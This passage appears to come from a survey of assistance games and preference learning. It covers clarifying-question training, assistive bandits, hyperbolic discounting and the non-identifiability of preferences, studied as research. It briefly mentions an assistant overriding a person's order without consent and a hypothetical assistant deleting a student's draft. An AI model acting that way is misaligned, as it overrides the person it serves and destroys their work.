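In principle, this framework drops the assumption that preferences stay fixed and allows for people who work out what they want as they talk. But GOOD treats someone who changes her mind the same as someone who gradually reveals a fixed wish, and it doesn't check whether the assistant caused the change. It also treats what she says as a sensible guide to her goals, and has no separate standard for whether she endorses them.

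### Training a language model to ask

GOOD adds goal tracking to an existing language model, but developers can also train the model itself to find out what the user wants. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue that RLHF discourages this because it mostly rewards each reply on its own. A clarifying question doesn't complete the task, so it tends to score worse than an immediate answer, even when that answer rests on a bad guess.

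Their method scores a reply by what happens afterwards. A second language model plays a user with a hidden goal, and the conversation continues for a few turns after the reply. The score for the whole conversation is

success at the goal − a penalty for length + a rating for engagement

and the reply's reward is the average over several simulated continuations. In one example, the user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote one straight away, and also made everything lower case and deleted common words, which nobody had asked for. The trained model first asked which options the user wanted. Neither reply solved the task at once, so both scored zero for immediate success. Looking two turns ahead, the question scored much higher because it led to the right program.

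After Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, its success rate rose from 9.3% to 13.0% on coding tasks and from 11.0% to 16.5% on maths problems. Instructing the original model to ask questions, without further training, raised its success rates to 11.0% and 12.5%.

The training also made the model ask more questions on a type of task it had not covered. The trained model asked for clarification on 53% of a set of ambiguous questions, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. But it also asked for clarification on 28% of clear questions, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. An assistant that accurately estimated how much an answer would help would make fewer of these unnecessary requests.

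In a study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. One participant complained that it asked for information she had already given. Another praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of". Each simulated user, by contrast, had a goal from the start and kept it, so CollabLLM's training assumes that people know what they want and that it stays fixed. The training also does not measure whether people endorse what they want. It does relax the assumption that people behave sensibly, since the simulated users imitate how people write and not how a noisily rational person would choose.

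### How well current models ask

Researchers usually test question-asking by hiding part of a task. *When and What to Ask* (2026) introduces AskBench, in which a language model acts as both user and examiner. If the assistant asks a question, the examiner reveals some of the missing information. If the assistant answers, the examiner marks the answer against the complete task.

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) separates finding out what the task is from carrying it out. A simulated user might begin with "I need something to keep him busy" when the real task is to buy a particular toy excavator. After each turn, the assistant ranked 15 candidate tasks, one of which was correct. When it stopped asking questions, the assistant ranked the correct task first 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for coding, averaged across 14 models.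 Random guessing would give about 7%.

Models that were good at carrying out tasks weren't necessarily good at identifying them. All 14 scored between 81% and 88% when the shopping task was fully specified, but when it wasn't, they differed widely in how high they ranked the right product. GPT-5.4 stopped after about two turns whatever the subject. The researchers turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting, so the models might do better in normal use.

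Fifty people also acted as the assistant for five products, with users who gave more detail at the start. They identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model. That gap is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The typical model scored about 25% on its own and 49.5% when given the conversations that people had conducted, so the models could evidently use the right information once someone had asked for it.

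In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) conclude instead that the main difficulty is interpreting the user's reply. Their training quickly taught a model when to ask, but its final answers remained much less accurate than its decisions about when to ask, even when it had decided correctly. The two findings are compatible because choosing from 15 candidates is easier than producing a correct answer.

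In Dai and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning also raised a small model's accuracy on vague shopping requests from 15% to 24% and cut the share of cases where the model was confident and wrong from 53% to 19%. Because it used slightly fewer turns after training, much of the improvement was in recognising its own uncertainty.

The number of questions matters as well as the final answer. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that models with similar accuracy could differ substantially in how efficiently they asked questions and when they stopped. Questions about preferences can also be harder to answer than questions about facts. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly used questions to clarify factual queries, whereas its system uses them to learn the preferences behind a subjective description.

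### Remembering the answers

In the original game, the assistant's belief contains everything it needs from the past. A language model usually starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones, so developers give it a memory, often as written notes.

Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) tested such notes in *MultiSessionCollab* with 100 simulated users. Each user worked with an assistant on 20 problems from each of five sets of tasks. Every user had three fixed preferences about how the assistant should behave, such as giving short replies with the key points at the end. When the assistant ignored a preference, the user corrected it and made no progress that turn. After each session, the assistant wrote down what it had learned.

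The notes generally helped, but their quality mattered. One small model's task success fell by 1.03% when it was given a memory. After it was trained with reinforcement learning to write notes that covered all the user's corrections, memory raised its success by 3.43%. In a 19-person study, participants found the assistants with memory more personal, but the assistants had trouble carrying preferences from one kind of task to another.

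*MultiSessionCollab* still assumes that users know their preferences and never change them. Newer tests drop the second assumption. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) notes that earlier tests rarely involved more than two or three revisions of the same fact, and includes users whose tastes develop over many sessions. *AlpsBench* (2026), which uses real conversations, found that models had difficulty with changing preferences and with information users only implied.

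Even an up-to-date note may not apply everywhere. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) compared four memory systems, each with four language models. Systems that searched past conversations for relevant passages rarely produced the right preference when the assistant had to make a decision. A system that kept its notes in files did better, but applied preferences where they didn't belong. Alice's assistant might make the same mistake by reading "wants healthier food" and ordering a salad for her friend's birthday party.

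### Can an assistance game be used for training?

Most of a language model's training happens without the person that an assistance game requires. One objection is therefore that the framework describes how a finished assistant should behave with a user but doesn't tell developers how to train one. On this view, it is still useful for analysing how information about people's goals reaches a system in use.

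Laidlaw and colleagues reply by describing how to turn the later stages of a language model's training into an assistance game. The actions are chat messages, and θ is a written task description that the user can see but the assistant can't. A language model plays the user, perhaps after training on real chats. When the conversation ends, another language model reads the description and judges whether the assistant completed the task.

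As in other assistance games, the assistant would have a reason to ask questions. It would also have less reason to deceive, because fooling the simulated user would not fool a judge who checks the result against the description. For coding, the judge could be a set of tests that the user never sees, so the assistant would gain by fixing bugs she hadn't noticed.

AssistanceZero shows that the approach can work in Minecraft, and CollabLLM already uses a hidden goal, a simulated user and a reward for reaching the goal. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a similar method that withholds parts of a complete specification during training. The objection is therefore too strong if it means that assistance games can't guide training at all. But these methods use a simulated person in place of a real one, so the assistant will learn to help whoever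 the simulation resembles.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) warns that overly cooperative simulators can make assistants look better than they are, and proposes training language models specifically to imitate users.

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), a small assistant did better on a standard test when its rewards came from the simulated user than when they came from a separate judge. Using the simulated user's rewards makes training cheaper, but it also removes the independent check that Laidlaw and colleagues' argument about deception relies on.

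Dai and colleagues compared their simulated shoppers with real ones, and the assistants identified the right product about equally often with both (42.0% and 40.9%). But the real shoppers were describing tasks they had already completed, so they knew what they wanted. The researchers could not run the same check for the vaguest requests, when a person may not yet have a particular product in mind.

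## A person who is still finding out what she likes

Someone who has never tasted a dish can't tell an assistant whether she likes it, however well the assistant asks, until she has tried it, perhaps more than once. Chan and colleagues model this as an *assistive multi-armed bandit*, in which the assistant helps a person who is learning her own preferences from experience. Their model drops the founding model's first assumption, that the person knows θ before the game begins.

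### Slot machines and dinners

A *multi-armed bandit* is a repeated choice between options whose payoffs are unknown at the start. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) explains that the name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, and that researchers first studied the problem to design medical trials that would produce useful data while harming patients as little as possible. The gambler can only learn about a machine by playing it, and every play on a poor machine is one she could have used on a better one. She has to balance *exploration*, trying options to learn about them, against *exploitation*, choosing whatever looks best so far.

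Chan and colleagues divide the gambler's job between two players. Each round has three steps:

1. The person asks for an option, based on what she has had before and how much she enjoyed it.
2. The assistant picks an option, which may not be the one she asked for.
3. The person sees what the assistant picked and feels the reward, which the assistant never observes.

θ is now the set of payoff distributions, one per option. It stays fixed, but neither player knows it. Regret here compares the pair with someone who plays the best option in every round.

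Helping someone who already knew her preferences would be easy. The assistant could count her requests and play the option she requested most often. Suppose there are two options, one worth 0.3 points more than the other, and she asks for the better one 73% of the time. A formula proved by Chan and colleagues shows that the assistant's total expected regret is at most 0.3/(√0.73 − √0.27)², or about 2.7 points, however long the game lasts. No strategy can guarantee such a limit in an ordinary bandit, where regret keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

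### One disappointing curry

Counting requests can fail badly if Alice is still learning what she likes. Suppose she scores each dinner 1 if she enjoys it and 0 if she doesn't. She knows she enjoys her usual salad half the time. She would enjoy a new lentil curry, which she has never tried, 80% of the time. She asks for the curry first, and after that for whichever dish has the better average so far. The assistant orders the dish she has requested most often, or the most recently requested one if there is a tie.

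There is a 20% chance that the first curry disappoints her. Its average is then 0 and the salad's is 0.5, so she asks for salad the next day. She has now asked for each dish once, and the assistant breaks the tie by ordering salad. She never eats the curry again, so nothing can correct her opinion of it. She loses 0.3 points a dinner (0.8 − 0.5) for as long as the arrangement lasts.

The dishes and numbers are invented, but Chan and colleagues prove that there are bandit problems in which this kind of learner and this kind of assistant can settle permanently on the worse option. The assistant also grows more confident with each request. If it assumes she is noisily rational, with β = 1 and a one-point difference between the dishes, ten requests for salad multiply its odds in favour of salad by about 22,000, even though all ten result from one bad curry. Unlike a random slip, a learner's mistake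 affects what she tries next, so it can lead her to repeat it.

Denrell and March described this trap well before the assistive bandit, in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), and called it the *hot stove effect*. If people repeat what has worked, they will probably retry an option they overrate and discover their mistake, but they may never retry one they underrate. This biases them against new and risky options.

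The bias remains even if a disappointed person tries an option less instead of giving it up. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers someone who tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average was positive but only once more if it was negative. If the option's true average is 0, a first average of +1 typically falls to about 0.17 after the ten extra tries, while a first average of −1 rises only to about −0.67 after the one extra try. If the payoffs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, her final average has an expected value of −0.14 and is negative 59% of the time.

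Better reasoning doesn't fully solve this. Denrell shows that people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule are right on average, but in a standard case most of them still end up underrating the option. He also cites evidence of the effect in real people, including experiments on risk-taking and research on why people underestimate how trustworthy others are.

### Second chances

An assistant can break the trap by occasionally ordering the curry anyway. Chan and colleagues prove that this works for anyone who most often asks for the option with the best average so far. The assistant keeps trying every option indefinitely, but in a shrinking share of the rounds. In the other rounds, it chooses the option she has requested most often. Her averages approach the true ones, her requests come to favour the best option, and the regret per round falls towards zero.

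For example, the assistant could order the curry at dinners 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which makes nine trials in the first 1,000 dinners. If Alice enjoys it at dinners 2 and 4, which happens 64% of the time, her average for the curry rises to 2/3 and she starts asking for it. If the curry were 0.3 points worse than the salad, she would lose 2.7 points over the nine trials, while she would lose about 300 by staying in the trap for 1,000 dinners.

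Denrell and March warn that protection against giving up too early also makes people persist with options that really are bad. The declining rate keeps that harm small. But the guarantee only covers the long run, and this assistant can be very slow. If Alice changed her mind about the curry after dinner 64, she would have to ask for it about 60 more times before it became her most frequent request. For most of those two months, the assistant would still order her salad.

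### A bad strategy that is easy to assist

A person who chooses well alone isn't necessarily the easiest to help. *Win-stay-lose-shift* is a simple strategy for rewards of 0 or 1, in which a person asks for the same option again after a 1 and for a random other option after a 0. If Alice used it alone on her two dishes, she would eat the curry five times out of seven in the long run. She would lose an average of 0.086 points a dinner, and this would never improve because she would switch dishes after every bad curry.

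With an assistant, the same strategy can do as well as any other. If Alice asks for the dish she has just eaten, she enjoyed it, and if she asks for something else, she didn't. The assistant can therefore work out every reward by treating her requests purely as reports on the previous meal, and then choose the next meal using the best bandit strategy available. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can match the lowest regret possible for a gambler who sees all her own rewards.

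A person who learns more sensibly may reveal less about what she likes. Someone who has enjoyed 19 curries out of 20 will ask for curry again whether or not she liked the last one, so her request doesn't show whether she liked it. In the office supplies game, too, the best behaviour for a person alone was not always the best for the pair.

Chan and colleagues also prove a limit on what any assistant can do. Suppose there are N options and the assistant picks a wrong one with probability at most f in a given round. Then her requests so far must contain at least

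(1 − f) log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which option is best, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that could equally well go either way. With four options and a 10% error rate, that is 0.8 bits, and with 16 options it is 2.6 bits. (With two options the formula never rises above zero, so it sets no limit.) Her requests can't contain more information about the best option than her own experience does. An assistant that always plays its best guess about her favourite therefore can't reach the lowest possible regret, because it doesn't let her try enough of the others.

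Alice is easy to assist when she uses win-stay-lose-shift, but only if the assistant knows that she is using it. If she sometimes switches because she had the same thing yesterday, an assistant that assumes she switches only after a bad dinner will record a good dinner as a bad one.

### Simulated learners

Chan and colleagues tested these results on simulated people who chose among four options for 50 rounds. Each option paid 1 with a fixed probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and otherwise nothing. The researchers trained a neural network to assist each kind of learner. With this help, win-stay-lose-shift learners had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy.

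They also trained an assistant for someone who knows her preferences and makes random slips, then paired it with the learners. This table gives the change in total reward compared with having no assistant:

| Learner's strategy | Assistant with the right human model | Assistant that assumes she knows her preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Upper credible limit (favours options that might turn out to be good) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
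| Epsilon-greedy (best so far 90% of the time, otherwise random) | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Thompson sampling (picks each option as often as she thinks it is the best) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Gittins index (close to optimal alone) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Four of the five learners would have been better off alone than with an assistant that assumed they knew what they liked. In a separate test, the researchers inferred the payoffs from each learner's first five requests. When they assumed that the learner knew her preferences, their estimates for three of the five were worse than estimates made without observing any requests.

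The opposite mistake, treating someone who knows her preferences as if she were still learning them, was less harmful. She gained 0.24 from the assistant trained for an epsilon-greedy learner, compared with 1.46 from the one trained for someone who knows her preferences. The epsilon-greedy assistant also helped every other learner except the Gittins index, which had little room for improvement. But it isn't enough to assume that a person is learning without knowing how she learns. The epsilon-greedy learner lost reward with every assistant except her own, including those trained for other learners.

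In another version of the game, the assistant chose in each round between picking an option itself and letting the person pick. It developed a three-stage routine that no one had programmed. It first tried the options evenly so that she could get to know them, then let her choose and watched, then kept playing what seemed to be her favourite. An assistant trained for someone who already knew her preferences skipped the first stage.

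These experiments had no human participants. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated people follow simple textbook strategies, and that an assistant wouldn't know a real person's strategy. A 2021 follow-up, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, considers people who avoid risk, but systematic bias is a larger problem than risk aversion. The model also leaves out lasting consequences. A bad option reduces the reward for only one round, which is roughly true of a curry but not of a tattoo. In the model, trying something also doesn't change what the person likes, and she doesn't mind if the assistant ignores her request.

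### Questions she can't answer yet

In the bandit problem, Alice has a list of options and can sample them all. Someone buying hiking boots can't do that, and may not know which features to compare. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) separates features by what a shopper needs before she can form a preference. She can give her budget if the assistant asks. She may need to see a few necklines before she knows which she likes, and she may need an explanation before she can choose between viscose and lyocell.

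The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Everyone wanted examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. They only had to write something down, so this doesn't show that they would still hold the preference after wearing the sweater.

Saracay and colleagues then tested five language models with simulated shoppers who formed preferences in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences from the start, but she ended up with the right product 27.6% of the time when it had to help her form them over five turns. No model exceeded 56% on this second task in any of the three product areas. The models asked plenty of questions and showed examples, but they didn't volunteer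 explanations of technical features.

Training can make a model better at helping people discover what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated user who starts with a vague wish, such as a poem with an animal in it. She can't answer "what kind of animal?", but a draft about a dog may make her realise that she wants the animal to be a pet. The language model is rewarded for each wish it helps her discover, minus a penalty for long replies. CollabLLM did worse in this setting because its training taught it to ask clarifying questions, which these users couldn't answer. In a study with 75 people, DiscoverLLM increased satisfaction and shortened the time they took.

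In both studies, the simulated user has fixed preferences to discover. Kim and colleagues point out that their assistant can therefore only reveal what she was already disposed to want. An assistant would have more influence over what a real person ends up wanting if she had no inclinations to begin with.

### Showing her fewer options

Some people have a favourite but can't reliably pick it out. An assistant could help them by removing the options they are likely to confuse with it. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone choosing between three routes. The first is best for her, but one time in ten she thinks the second is better. If a navigation app shows her only the first and third, she always chooses the first, because she never confuses those two.

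Here, the app has left out her second choice and kept her third. Song and colleagues call an assistant misaligned if it ranks the options differently from the person, and they prove that some misalignment helps. If only her favourite has any value to her, the best assistant ranks it first and everything else in reverse order, so the shortlist tends to contain her favourite and the options she finds easiest to reject. Misalignment hurts her if the assistant moves her favourite down the list. It also tends to hurt if the assistant swaps two options she values almost as highly as her favourite, or if her own choices are very unreliable.

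Song and colleagues suggest that designers shouldn't always personalise an assistant as closely as they can. That goes further than the result supports for someone like Alice. The helpful disagreements are about options she shouldn't choose anyway, and the assistant still has to know her favourite, which nobody knows yet if she is still finding out what she likes.

They also studied one shortlist serving many people, using about 5,000 people's rankings of sushi. A simulated restaurant put three of five kinds of sushi on its menu. When the diners were bad at recognising what they liked, a fixed menu helped a large share of them. Beyond a certain level of accuracy, it helped fewer, because more of them could have found their favourite among all five kinds. At most levels of accuracy, the menu with the highest total value also left more people worse off than the alternatives did. The data couldn't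 show whether two people ranked sushi differently because of taste or error, so the researchers treated every ranking as correct and simulated the diners' mistakes by adding random errors.

Their model has one round, so the person learns nothing from her choice. This matters if her ranking comes from a few early experiences. Suppose she ranks the second route below the first because she once got stuck in traffic on it. An app that always hides the second route protects her from choosing it by mistake, but also prevents her from finding out that it is usually faster.

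### Trying things on someone's behalf

The assistant in Chan and colleagues' model has two features that would make a real assistant hard to tolerate. It can order curry for someone who has just asked for salad, and although she sees what arrives, she can't refuse it. It also observes only her next request, so it can't tell how bad the experience was.

The obvious safeguard is to propose the curry and let her decline. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, study assistants that work this way, for example by suggesting edits to a document. In their model, the probability that the person accepts a proposal is

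σ(κ[ΔV − ρ g(d)])

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. ΔV is how much better the proposal would make things for her, d is how far it departs from what she has now, and g(d) is the effort of judging a change that large. ρ is how strongly that effort puts her off, and κ is how decisively she responds. She may therefore reject a good proposal because it is too much work to check.

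Zhu and colleagues prove that she will probably reject the proposals that reveal most about ρ. In their illustration, she has a 50% chance of accepting a change of size 2, but the most informative change is about size 3, which she would accept only about 17% of the time. An assistant that plans ahead therefore has some reason to propose changes she probably won't want. They tested this in simulations where only the final result counted, so the annoyance of rejecting proposals did not directly count against the assistant.

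However, proposals don't get Alice out of the curry trap if the assistant needs her agreement before each trial. After one bad curry she expects the next to be bad too, so she will decline it every time. The assistant learns something from each rejection, but Alice doesn't learn how the dish tastes.

Alice could instead agree in advance that the assistant may occasionally order something she has written off, until she tells it to stop. She might not want curry tonight, but she can understand that one bad meal is weak evidence. Many people would risk 2.7 points for a possible 300. That makes it worth asking her, and because one conversation takes little effort, the assistant should ask rather than assume she agrees.

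A recommender system can offer a similar choice as a setting, and *Exploration on Demand* (2025) describes one that lets users switch exploration on. A language model judged the recommendations in place of users. Recommendations with exploration won 61% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the length of the list, when the system had 50 items of a user's history, but only 38% to 48% when it had 10. If real users agree with the language model, many newcomers would leave exploration off when the system has the least information about them.

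Some trials need no separate permission. If Alice asks for "something healthy", ordering the curry is one way to do what she asked. If she asks for the salad, replacing it is acceptable only if she has already agreed to substitutions. A trial that could do lasting harm, such as giving a new supplement to someone with health problems, needs that person's informed agreement to that specific trial. The bandit results can't justify going ahead without asking, because they assume that a bad round has no lasting effect.

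It also matters who benefits. Alice eats the nine curries herself and benefits from whatever she learns. A company that learns from millions of users can give some of them bad options to benefit others, or itself. Medicine has rules for this situation. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* describes the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Belmont Report of 1979, both written after abusive experiments on people. It contrasts them with social media and generative AI, which constantly experiment on people without comparable institutional checks. Bird, Barocas and colleagues, in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, argue that autonomous experimentation has its own risks, and that some of the usual safeguards don't work well for it. If nobody at the company decided to run a particular trial, a person can consent to it only if the company has told her in general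 terms what the system may try and given her a way to opt out.

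## A person whose choices go against her own judgement

Alice gave up on the lentil curry because she was wrong about how much she would enjoy it. People also make choices they think are bad, even when they know what they will get. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. An assistant could learn to predict almost perfectly when that person will smoke and still be wrong about what they value.

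If a system assumes that a smoker is noisily rational, meaning that her mistakes are random, it will take a thousand cigarettes as overwhelming evidence that she wants to smoke. Evans and colleagues instead use a model that allows for two systematic weaknesses, in which the person may have false beliefs and may give too much weight to whatever comes soonest.

### A doughnut at the counter

Suppose Alice divides the value of anything she has to wait for by one plus the delay. A doughnut is worth 8 to her when she eats it. A salad is worth 12, but the benefit comes one step later, when she feels better in the afternoon.

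| When she compares them | Doughnut | Salad |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps before lunch | 8/4 = 2 | 12/5 = 2.4 |
| Two steps before | 8/3 = 2.67 | 12/4 = 3 |
| One step before | 8/2 = 4 | 12/3 = 4 |
| At the counter | 8/1 = 8 | 12/2 = 6 |

Alice prefers the salad until just before lunch, when she starts to prefer the doughnut. Researchers call this pattern *hyperbolic discounting*. The original assistance game uses exponential discounting, which multiplies the value by the same γ for every step of delay, so Alice would rank the two meals the same way however far ahead she compared them. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that only exponential discounting guarantees this consistency, and that people in experiments reverse their preferences as hyperbolic discounting predicts.

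Now suppose the canteen lets Alice order three steps ahead and change her order at the counter. She orders the salad, then switches to the doughnut. What an assistant learns about the values of the salad, S, and the doughnut, D, depends on its human model.

If the assistant assumes that she doesn't discount and is rational apart from random slips, her two choices contradict each other. When slips are equally likely at both times, the best explanation is that she values the meals about equally. If the assistant sees only what she finally bought, it concludes that she prefers doughnuts, and it grows more confident with every lunch.

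A *naive* person discounts hyperbolically but doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. If the assistant assumes that Alice is naive, it can learn from both of her choices. The early order means that S/5 > D/4, so the salad is worth more than 1.25 times as much as the doughnut. The switch means that D > S/2, so the salad is worth less than twice as much. The true ratio, 1.5, is within this range.

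A self-aware person, whom the research papers call *sophisticated*, knows that she will switch. An early order that she can change without penalty won't affect what she eats, so the assistant learns little more from the order and the switch than that S is less than 2D. If a self-aware Alice wanted the salad, she would commit herself, for example by walking to a café that sells the same salad but no doughnuts. Three steps ahead, the salad is worth 0.4 points more to her than the doughnut, so she would accept a detour that lost her up to 0.4 points. An assistant with the self-aware model could then infer that the salad is worth between 1.25 and 2 times as much as the doughnut. With either of the other models, it could explain the detour only as a slip or a fondness for walking, because the canteen has the same salad.

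Self-awareness can also hide a preference. In an example from Skalse and Abate, joining a gym is worth −1 point, exercising a step later is worth −16, and the benefit a step after that is worth 30. Before joining, the whole plan with discounting is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so a naive person joins. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. A self-aware person foresees this and never joins. An assistant that assumed she was rational would conclude that getting fit wasn't worth the effort to her, even though the plan is worth 13 points without discounting.

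### Inferring the weakness and the preference together

The assistant doesn't need to know in advance which kind of person it is watching. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that considers many possible people, who differ in what they value, what they believe, how noisy their choices are, and whether they are rational, naive or self-aware. These people can also discount more or less steeply than Alice, because the program divides a value at delay d by 1 + kd and treats k as unknown.

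The program predicts what each of these people would do, including what she expects herself to do later. The naive person expects her future self to measure delays from today, while the self-aware person knows that her future self will measure them from the moment of choice. The program then uses Bayes' rule to favour the people whose predicted behaviour fits what it observed.

The researchers tested it on a small street map with two branches of a doughnut shop, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. In one case, a diner ignores the nearer doughnut shop and heads for the café, but turns into the other doughnut shop just before she gets there. The program infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, but not so much more that she could resist them.

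In another case, she walks to the café by a long route that bypasses the second doughnut shop. She may be avoiding temptation. But if the noodle shop on the way is closed, she may have been heading there, unaware that it was closed. The distinction matters to an assistant because telling her that the noodle shop is closed would correct a false belief but wouldn't help her resist a doughnut.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same routes. In the first experiment, 120 participants had already seen the diner choose the café twice and knew that she had accurate information. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. In the second, 71 people saw one route without this background and wrote their own explanations, which mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The program gave the same three kinds of explanation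 the highest scores.

The third experiment tested most directly whether a preference can be inferred when it goes against most of the choices. The diner chose doughnuts twice and the café once, and the program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A version that did not model time-inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Among 50 people, 54% judged that she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, which is compatible with an even split.

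All three experiments tested whether the program interprets behaviour as people do, not whether its interpretations are correct. The diner was a line on a map, so there were no real preferences to check the program's answers against. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

### Five explanations for one lunch

Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted values, 12 for the salad and 8 for the doughnut, as Alice's preferences and the discounting as her weakness. Her behaviour doesn't establish this, because she may just like ordering salads and eating doughnuts.

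In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns her reward into behaviour and includes all her biases. A pair (p, R) fits her behaviour if p(R) is exactly what she does in every situation. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit, because the planner can ignore the reward and simply output the behaviour.

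At least five pairs fit Alice's lunch:

| Planner | Reward | How to help her |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | R: salad 12, doughnut 8 | Serve the salad |
| Short-sighted, but reversed to seek low reward | −R: salad −12, doughnut −8 | Serve the doughnut |
| Rational | 1 point for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Leave her alone |
| Anti-rational, always choosing the worst option | −1 point for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Make her do something else |
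| Fixed habit | 0 for everything | Anything will do |

All five predict the same behaviour, so watching her for longer can't distinguish between them. Even if the assistant knew what she would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, it still couldn't tell what she wants.

They also cite a theorem that, without further assumptions, every policy the assistant could follow risks at least half the largest possible regret. Comparing R with −R in the first two rows shows why. Serving the salad loses nothing if R is right and 4 points if −R is right. Serving the doughnut does the reverse. Flipping a coin loses an average of 2 points either way. For any policy, the two losses add up to 4, so at least one is 2 or more.

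### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

In any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward produces Alice's behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The fixed habit is the behaviour plus a reward of zero, which makes it almost as simple as a fitting pair can be. The rational and anti-rational pairs in the table are also close to this minimum.

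Even if Alice's behaviour is easiest to describe with the short-sighted planner and the numbers 12 and 8, the program for the habit can contain that same calculation. It works out what a short-sighted person with those values would do, outputs that action, and gives the reward as zero. This adds very little length.

Armstrong and Mindermann suspect, but do not prove, that a reasonable account of a real person is much more complex than these alternatives, because it also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large they are. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of someone's biases would have to include such details. People also disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier answers.

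The case against relying on simplicity doesn't depend on the conjecture, though. Even if the reasonable account were the simplest of all, its reversed version would need only two extra minus signs, so a preference for simplicity can't reliably distinguish what Alice wants from its exact opposite.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the habit. Limiting only the reward's complexity doesn't either, since a reward of zero is as simple as possible. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the last three pairs in the table, but not the reversed twin.

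### What extra assumptions can settle

Evans and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding most of the possibilities in the table. They consider only people who try, with varying success, to get what they value, so the reversed planner and the fixed habit start with a probability of zero. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption *normative*, because it concerns what counts as reasonable and can't come from observation alone. They accept that such assumptions can work. People interpret one another's behaviour every day and often agree, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share some of these assumptions.

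Some of these assumptions are easy to accept, such as that Alice isn't looking for the worst possible lunch. It is harder to decide whether she gave in to temptation or sincerely changed her mind, because someone could reasonably argue that her choice at the counter reflected what she really wanted and that she ordered the salad to feel virtuous. Aiming for what she would choose with ideal judgement doesn't avoid this problem, since someone still has to define ideal judgement.

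The assistant could use other evidence, such as what Alice says. Suppose it thinks temptation and a sincere change of mind are equally likely. It expects her to say that she regrets the doughnut 60% of the time if she was tempted and 20% of the time if she changed her mind. Hearing her say so would raise the probability of temptation to 75%, but an assistant that swapped the two percentages would lower it to 25%. Speech is also behaviour, and a sufficiently strange planner can explain any remark. Her words can help a great deal once the assistant assumes that she is usually sincere, although people often say one thing and choose another.

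Looking at how a person reaches her decision might help too. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who stays in against a very confident opponent. She may want the money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. Both calculations lead to the same move. If she were a computer program, we could tell which one she had made by reading the code, if we knew what its variables referred to, but nobody can yet read a brain that way.

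### Learning the bias from data

An assistant that assumes the wrong bias can do worse than one that assumes none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. An assistant that attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that he enjoys writing late into the night, and delete his draft so that he could do it again.

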